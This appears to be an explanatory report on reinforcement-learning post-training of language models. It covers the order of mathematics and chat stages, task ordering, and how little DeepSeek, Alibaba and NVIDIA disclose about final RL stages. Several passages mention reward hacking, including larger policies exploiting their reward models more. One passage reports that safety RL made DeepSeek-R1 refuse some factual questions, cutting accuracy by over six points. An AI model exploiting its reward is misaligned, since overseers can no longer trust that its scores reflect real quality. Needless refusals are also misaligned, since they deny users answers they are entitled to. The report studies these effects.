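In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on two models of similar size and found that the better order differed between them. They used a correctness reward for about 8,500 mathematics problems and an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 7,500 chat prompts. Each model made two passes through each set, for a total of about 480 GRPO steps, and the runs that mixed the two sets had the same total. The last column shows the average across mathematics, chat, instruction-following and general-knowledge benchmarks.

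| Model | Training | Mathematics | Chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat, then mathematics | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixed | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |

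Qwen did slightly better with chat first, but Llama did much worse because the later mathematics stage wiped out its chat ability. (The chat average can be negative because one of its three benchmarks runs from −100 to 100.) Cai and colleagues recommend training chat first based on the Qwen runs, but their Llama results contradict this. The Llama runs also used easier mathematics problems, so the model family may not be the only reason for the reversal. None of these scores has an error bar, though noise is unlikely to explain a 31-point difference in chat.

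The team also varied the length of the stages on Qwen. After four passes of chat training alone, the chat average was 50.7. Following this with two passes of mathematics training reduced it to 47.2, and four passes instead of two reduced it to 40.3. Doubling the mathematics stage roughly tripled the drop in the chat average and didn't improve the mathematics score, which was 61.6 after two passes and 60.0 after four.

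Whether the gains in mathematics lasted also depended on how the reward was defined. When the team rewarded only correct answers, mathematics scores rose in the first stage and then dropped sharply during chat training. When the reward also required the reasoning and the reply to appear between the right tags in the right order, first-stage scores were lower but kept rising in the second stage. A test of training order could therefore have reached a different conclusion depending on which reward it used.

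The method in the paper's title may make the choice of order less important. In mixed training, the mathematics and chat updates sometimes pull a part of the network in opposing directions. If g is the update from one task and h the update from the other, and their dot product g·h is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h,

which removes the part of g that works directly against h. It does this separately for each module of the network. The overall score reached 44.9 on Qwen and 30.2 on Llama, higher than either order or plain mixing.

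### Ordering tasks by the damage they do

Trying every order quickly becomes expensive, since four tasks already have 24 possible orders. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, predict the best one from four single-task runs. They train the model on each task alone and measure what that does to every other task:

effect of j on i = log(accuracy on i after training on j) − log(accuracy on i before).

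They assume that these effects stay the same throughout training, and that training on a task always brings accuracy on that task to the same level. Under these assumptions, the final accuracy on a task depends only on which tasks come after it, and the best order is the one in which later stages do the least harm to earlier tasks.

In the paper's own tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, training on general questions lowered the writing score from 74.2% to 63.0%, an effect of −0.16. Training on writing raised the general-question score from 41.5% to 42.0%, an effect of +0.01. The method therefore places writing after general questions, and its full recommended order is code, mathematics, general questions, then writing. This is a "checks first" order because a language-model judge scores the writing by comparing answers.

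Training in that order beat training on all the tasks together on the same prompts. Mathematics scored 60.4% against 54.8%, general questions 52.2% against 48.8%, code 35.4% against 32.1% and writing 84.2% against 83.0%. The team also tested three other orders, all of which put mathematics after general questions. In two of them, general questions scored only 39.0% and 36.3%. Writing changed much less, scoring 79% and 82% (each ±2 points) in other orders. The largest effect of order was therefore between two rule-checked tasks, and the position of the preference-scored task may have mattered less. The result also slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the team measured the effects on the same test sets it used to judge the finished models.

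*Omni-Thinker* and Cai and colleagues both found that training on mathematics made the model's token choices less varied and training on chat or writing made them more varied, but they recommend opposite orders. Cai and colleagues argue that the extra variety helps a model explore in a later mathematics stage, so chat should come first. *Omni-Thinker* argues that it harms tasks with exact answers, so writing should come last. As support, the paper reports that when the team raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 while training on general questions alone, the score fell from 51.4% to 13.9%. Both effects could be real, and which is stronger could depend on the model and how varied its answers are initially.

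### Sequences against mixtures

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Korean model's reasoning got slightly worse when preference RL followed rule-checked RL, and that switching to batches containing both kinds of task preserved the gains of both. The report gives no scores for the comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Other studies compare sequences with mixtures using only tasks that a program can check. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, science, logic and code. RL in successive stages raised scores by an average of 24.9% over the starting model, while RL on the mixed data raised them by 12.6%. SFT in successive stages seriously harmed performance, and the logic score fell from 31.0% to 9.0%. The researchers found that RL on different tasks changed the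 weights in almost perpendicular directions, so one task's changes barely disturbed another's. They trained only small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA), which may have limited the interference.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion on logic tasks. With a fixed total budget, training in three successive blocks did worse than uniform mixing, by more than the noise in the tests. The paper attributes this to some forgetting and adaptation time at each change of block. It also notes that several studies reporting gains from staged training didn't hold the total budget fixed. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixed RL with merging separately trained models, so it doesn't test the effect of order.

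A later rule-checked stage can harm skills learned in earlier ones more than Zhu and colleagues found. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on mathematics, search, e-commerce tasks and instruction following, in that order, and repeated their evaluations over three runs. The agent's AIME 2026 score was 25.8% after mathematics and 23.3% after search, then fell to 6.0% after e-commerce. Its accuracy on a search benchmark fell from 45.2% to 14.6% in the e-commerce stage.

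That stage began with SFT on examples of tool use, which might explain the damage, but the search stage began the same way and left mathematics nearly intact. The last stage then raised the search score back to 33.5% without any search training. Some of the lost skill must still have been in the network, so a low score halfway through a recipe doesn't necessarily mean that the skill is gone. The team deliberately studied a single order, so its results show how much stages can interfere but not whether another order would have interfered less.

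### How far do small experiments carry over?

The preference stages in these experiments are about as large as those in published recipes, but the reasoning stages are much smaller. Each of Yin and colleagues' stages involved 61,440 answers, and the chat stage in Cai and colleagues' runs involved about 120,000. Both totals fall between the size of Nemotron-Cascade 2's preference stage and the maximum possible for R1's last 400 steps. R1-Zero's rule-checked training used 5.3 million answers, about 40 times as many as the mathematics stage in Cai and colleagues' runs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a short preference stage does than of how much of its effect would survive thousands of steps of reasoning RL.

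Preference RL cut verbosity in Nemotron-Cascade, but it had little to cut in these two experiments because they also limited answers to about 3,000 or 4,000 tokens. Their reward models were about as large as the policies or larger, which lowers the risk of reward hacking.

The finding most likely to hold for other models is that a longer rule-checked stage after preference training removes more of the chat gain, because it appears in both a 7-billion-parameter experiment and Olmo 3's 32B model. The result on which order works better is much less likely to hold, since it reversed between two models of almost the same size.

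Testing the order on a large model doesn't require repeating the whole recipe. DeepSeek could have gone back to Dev3 and rerun R1's final RL stage with the mixed steps before the rule-checked ones. At R1-Zero's average pace, that would have cost about $33,000.

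## What do the reports leave out about the final stage?

Even with $33,000 to spend, an outside team couldn't run that test on DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek hasn't released the necessary details. Its training data is unpublished, as Scientific American noted when Nature published the R1 paper, and it hasn't said how many of the prompts in the last 400 training steps were chat requests. Alibaba doesn't even give the length of Qwen3's last stage.

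The table covers the last RL stage of eight recipes, or in R1's case the 400 steps with a preference reward. "Given" means an outsider could use what the developer published. "Partly" means some of the information is missing or two published figures conflict. The last column covers scores from immediately before and after the stage.

| Recipe | Steps | Prompts | Task mix | Reward model or judge | Reward weights | Stopping rule | Scores before and after |
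|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Given | Partly | Absent | Given | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Qwen3-32B | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent | Given |
| Kimi k1.5 (shortening by RL) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent | Partly |
| Tülu 3 | Given | Given | Given | None used | Given | Partly | Given |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given | Given |
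| Llama Nemotron Super | Given | Given | Given | Given | Only one reward | Partly | Partly |
| Llama Nemotron Ultra | Given | Partly | Given | Given | Only one reward | Absent | Absent |
| ZAYA1-8B | Given | Partly | Partly | Partly | Given | Partly | Partly |

Some of these grades are debatable. DeepSeek gets "partly" for its stopping rule because it explains why it stopped early but reports no test that led it to choose 400. It also gets "partly" for its reward weights because it publishes a sum of rewards but not the scale of each term.

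Neither Alibaba nor NVIDIA reports enough to work out the gain per training step in the final stage. Alibaba reports that general RL raised Qwen3-32B's ArenaHard score by 4.4 points, but not how many steps that took. NVIDIA reports that Llama Nemotron Ultra's preference stage took 30 steps, but gives no score from before it.

Developers disclose least about how they decide when to stop training. In the table, only Ai2 explains this fully, for Olmo 3, and its explanation amounts to running out of computing time. NVIDIA picked some Llama Nemotron checkpoints by their benchmark scores, which is a kind of stopping rule but inflates the result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each test score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. That is as large as many of the changes developers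 report for their last stage. Readers could allow for this if developers reported how many checkpoints they chose from.

### What DeepSeek added after January 2025

DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint on R1 described the final stage in a single paragraph. It explained which rewards applied to which tasks, but for the preference pairs and prompts it referred to the pipeline used for V3. Much more was public by the time Nature published the paper in September.

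| Detail | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first RL stage | "Until convergence" | Still no step count |
| Length of the second RL stage | Absent | 1,700 steps, the last 400 with preference rewards |
| RL questions | Kinds of task | Counts for each kind |
| Reward models | What each one scores | Training data and the judge's full prompt as well |
| Scores between stages | None for R1's intermediate checkpoints | Scores for Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 |
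| Reward hacking | A warning | A plot from one run |
| Cost of training | Absent | $294,000, with no split between R1's RL stages |

Scientific American reports that DeepSeek responded to peer reviewers by toning down its humanlike descriptions of R1 and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The reviewers also raised the suspicion that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told them that it hadn't copied reasoning examples from those models, but that V3-Base had probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web.

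Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, one of the reviewers, says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. Neither news account reports that a reviewer got DeepSeek to disclose the 400-step figure, so DeepSeek may have volunteered it.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* breaks down the science questions by subject (46.5% chemistry, 30.7% biology, 15.5% physics and 7.3% other subjects). It doesn't give the split between chat and reasoning in the last 400 steps, which matters far more for judging the preference reward.

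DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model for one pass on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, but set no length limit when using it to score answers. It could therefore have scored summaries longer than any text in its training data. This probably mattered little, since the final R1's summaries averaged 689 tokens on ArenaHard.

In January DeepSeek reported that R1 did worse than V3 on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, mainly because R1 had started refusing some questions after safety RL. DeepSeek put R1's accuracy without safety RL at over 70%. The finished model scores 63.7%, so the safety reward lowered accuracy by more than six points. The corresponding discussion in the Nature supplement leaves out that comparison, although the 63.7% is still in the table. DeepSeek presumably had a version of the model without safety RL, or at least a checkpoint from before it, and that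 version's other scores would help to separate the effects of the rewards in the final stage.

*DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a set of blog notes on the revised paper, points out that R1-Zero's training curve used to end at about 8,500 steps and now runs past 10,000, with one line going flat at the end. The blogger suspects that DeepSeek extended the line artificially, but this is speculation, and a model that had stopped improving would produce the same flat line. DeepSeek could have settled the question by releasing the training log. The notes also wrongly state that R1 never beat R1-Zero on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8% and R1-Zero 77.9%.

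In a commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, a harsher critic objected to the undisclosed training data and the difficulty of reproducing the work. The critic also asks, in a companion post titled *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, what standards should apply when companies publish large models as scientific achievements. The complaint about data is fair, but Qwen3 would do much worse by the same standard, because its last stage has no published step count, prompt count or reward weights.

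### An outside assessment of Alibaba

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores AI companies on disclosure in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, giving one point or none for each indicator. The center's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, relies mainly on the Qwen3 technical report. The first sixteen indicators concern training data, and Alibaba earned points for three of them: naming the models that produced its synthetic data, explaining their purpose, and disclosing the size of its dataset.

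Alibaba trained Qwen3's reward model on human preference data, but Stanford CRFM found nothing about the annotators' instructions, location or pay. The one passage on human annotators describes checking solutions for the first SFT stage, and CRFM couldn't tell whether it covered all of Alibaba's annotation work. The instructions matter because they define what the reward model learned to prefer. For example, if annotators were told to value thoroughness, a bias toward long answers would result directly from that instruction.

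The index isn't designed to detect the gaps in the table above, since none of those sixteen indicators covers the number of RL steps, the reward weights or the share of prompts that a reward model scored. The point for dataset size is based on Alibaba's pretraining figures, about 36 trillion tokens, so a company can earn it without disclosing how many prompts it used in any RL stage.

CRFM's sample answers show that some points require little detail. The sample answer on the purpose of synthetic data is one sentence, which names the model that writes instruction data and the model that writes candidate answers for people to compare. An outsider would need far more information to repeat a preference stage.

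### How long is a step?

Even a published step count can mislead. If S is the number of steps, B the number of prompts in each step, G the number of answers per prompt and q the share of prompts that go to the reward model, the learned reward scores

S × B × G × q

answers. The step count supplies only S. The next table converts five stages into steps of R1's size, which is 512 answers, and assumes that the reward model scored everything (q = 1).

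| Stage | Steps | Answers per step | Total answers | Length in R1-sized steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade, preference RL | 800 | 1,024 | 819,200 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last 400 steps | 400 | 512 | 204,800 | 400 |
| ZAYA1-8B, behavioural RL | 384 | 2,048 | 786,432 | 1,536 |
| Llama Nemotron Ultra, preference RL | 30 | 288 or 2,304 | 8,640 or 69,120 | 17 or 135 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, preference RL | 25 | 2,048 | 51,200 | 100 |

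The final stages of R1 and ZAYA1-8B have almost the same number of training steps, but the number of answers generated differs. For Llama Nemotron Ultra, there are two possible values for the total number of answers, because NVIDIA's batch size could count either answers or prompts.

Llama Nemotron Super ran 1,000 preference steps, the most of any recipe in the first table. At a batch size of 64, they covered 64,000 prompts or pairs, while Nemotron-Cascade's 800 steps covered 102,400 prompts.

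Developers may also define a step differently. DeepSeek's supplement gives the settings for a related RL run on a 32-billion-parameter model. In that run, the model generated 8,192 answers at a time. DeepSeek split them into 16 batches of 512, updated the model once on each batch, and then used the updated model to generate new answers. It counted each update as a step.

If R1's final stage worked the same way, its 400 preference steps contained only 25 rounds of fresh answers. Another developer might reasonably call each round a step and report the same training as 25 steps, which is also the number for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

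The two arrangements differ because the later updates in a round use answers that an older version of the policy wrote. In DeepSeek's arrangement, the policy has already changed 15 times before it learns from the last batch. When a flaw in the reward model starts to earn the policy more reward, then until the next round samples new answers, the policy can exploit the flaw further only by making answers it has already sampled more probable. It is unclear how much this slows reward hacking.

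The number of answers measures exposure better than the number of steps does, but it doesn't measure how far the model moved. A high learning rate or a loose clip can move the policy a long way on few answers. In Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. DeepSeek doesn't publish that divergence for R1's last 400 steps.

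Anyone with the weights from the start and end of a stage can estimate the KL divergence between them without the developer's help. Ai2 released Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at both 750 and 2,300 RL steps, so an outside researcher could measure how much the extra 1,550 steps changed it. For R1, the same measurement would require the checkpoint from step 1,300.

### What the missing details prevent

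The R1 paper doesn't give the task mix, so R1's reward models could have scored almost any number of answers up to 204,800. If chat and safety prompts made up only 10% of the last 400 steps, the reward models scored about 20,000 answers, fewer than were scored in Nemotron-Cascade 2's 25 steps. No maximum can be calculated for Qwen3, because Alibaba doesn't give the number of steps or prompts for general RL.

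Missing reward weights leave as much room for doubt. Suppose the reward for a chat answer is w × m + l, where m is the reward model's score, l is a language-consistency score, and w is a weight. If the two scores vary independently within a group, the reward model accounts for this share of the variance in the total:

w²s_m² / (w²s_m² + s_l²).

Here s_m and s_l are the standard deviations of the reward-model and language-consistency scores within the group. If s_m is 0.5 and s_l is 0.05 (invented values), the reward model accounts for 99% of the variance when w = 1, 50% when w = 0.1, and 1% when w = 0.01. GRPO's advantages depend on these differences within a group, so the same formula can produce either a preference stage or a language-consistency stage, depending on the weight.

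DeepSeek writes its sum without a weight, which suggests w = 1, but it may have rescaled the scores before adding them. The only published hint is the reward axis in its plot of reward hacking, which runs from 3 to 5. The language score can't exceed 1, so if DeepSeek used the reward model's raw scores, they probably dominated the total for chat prompts.

Gaps in the scores let readers credit a gain to whichever ingredient they find most plausible. The blog notes on the Nature version attribute R1's improvement in coding partly to software-engineering examples in the second SFT stage, such as program repair and web development, which DeepSeek hadn't mentioned in January. That may well be right for everyday programming. But R1's Codeforces rating rose nearly five times as much in the final RL stage as in that SFT stage, and DeepSeek's scores can't show which of the final stage's rewards was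 responsible.

Outside researchers also can't check which features a reward model overvalues if they don't have access to it. NVIDIA trained Llama Nemotron Super against a publicly available reward model, so researchers can score the finished model's answers with it, ask people to judge the same answers, and compare the results. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen3, because Alibaba describes its reward model only as trained on human preference data.

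Another team would need all of these details to rebuild a stage. With DeepSeek's judge prompt and its count of 66,000 preference pairs, the team could make a similar helpfulness model, but it would have to find its own questions and answers, then guess the task mix and the scale of the rewards. If the copy behaved differently from R1, the team couldn't tell whether the recipe was fragile or its own guesses were wrong.

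### Projects that publish the whole record

Ai2 releases data, code and training logs, so the team that re-ran OLMo 2's post-training could confirm from Ai2's log that its run made the same number of DPO updates. Outsiders can't do even this modest check for Qwen3's general RL or R1's last 400 steps.

Marin, an open development project with non-profit funding, goes further by publishing its failures. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes the post-training of its Snowball model, which has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active per token. The team trained more than 100 versions and recorded each one's data, code, experiments and design decisions on a public map. Fourteen of those versions lie on the path to the released model, linked by 15 connections that each represent SFT, rule-checked RL, a preference method called final-token preference optimisation, or merging.

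A simple chain of 14 models would have 13 connections, so the two extra ones presumably come from merges, in which a model has more than one parent. Such a model may not have a single final reward, since one parent could have finished training on rule-checked rewards and another on preference rewards. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Super is also a merge of several checkpoints, so its list of stages simplifies how it was trained.

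Feuer also reports that most of Snowball's checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, even though each generation improved overall. Developers who publish only the models that led to a release leave out most of the evidence on what a stage can do. More than 85 of Marin's models didn't lead to the release, and a researcher would look among those for the same two stages in different orders.

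The fullest records so far come from models that trail the strongest ones. The project estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer also writes that open-source RL software is immature compared with what the leading laboratories use, and that very little high-quality RL data is public. The lag limits what we can learn from the records about the largest recipes, because a preference stage may behave differently on a stronger policy. While developing Nemotron 3, NVIDIA saw larger policies exploit their reward models more.

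### Why developers might leave these details out

DeepSeek and Alibaba don't explain their omissions. DeepSeek comes closest in its January 2025 paper on R1, where it refers to V3's pipeline. This suggests that it saw the preference data as routine and already covered. R1's novelty was its rule-checked RL, which takes up most of the paper. The other reports fit this inference too. For example, Alibaba gives the exact number of problems for Qwen3's reasoning RL, 3,995, but no number for general RL.

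Contracts may be another reason for the omissions, because a company that buys preference data may have no right to publish it. Feuer writes that other new AI laboratories have bought closed datasets from brokers. But Feuer doesn't name the laboratories, and nothing links this practice to the recipes in the table.

Commercial secrecy may also explain some of the omissions. A company's record of which replies its users prefer is hard for competitors to copy, whereas anyone can download public mathematics problems and check the answers. Publishing training data can also invite accusations, and DeepSeek was already facing the claim that it had trained on OpenAI's outputs. These motives are guesses, and they explain missing datasets much better than missing step counts.

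The development process may also be too untidy to summarise. A team that pauses a run, changes the prompts and restarts from an earlier checkpoint has no single step count or task mix to report. Snowball's map shows how complicated one model's history can become, and MiniMax has described stopping its RL to recalibrate a judge. But DeepSeek knew its schedule well enough to publish step counts of 1,700 and 400. It could also have published the share of chat prompts in those 400 steps, a single number, without revealing any of the prompts.
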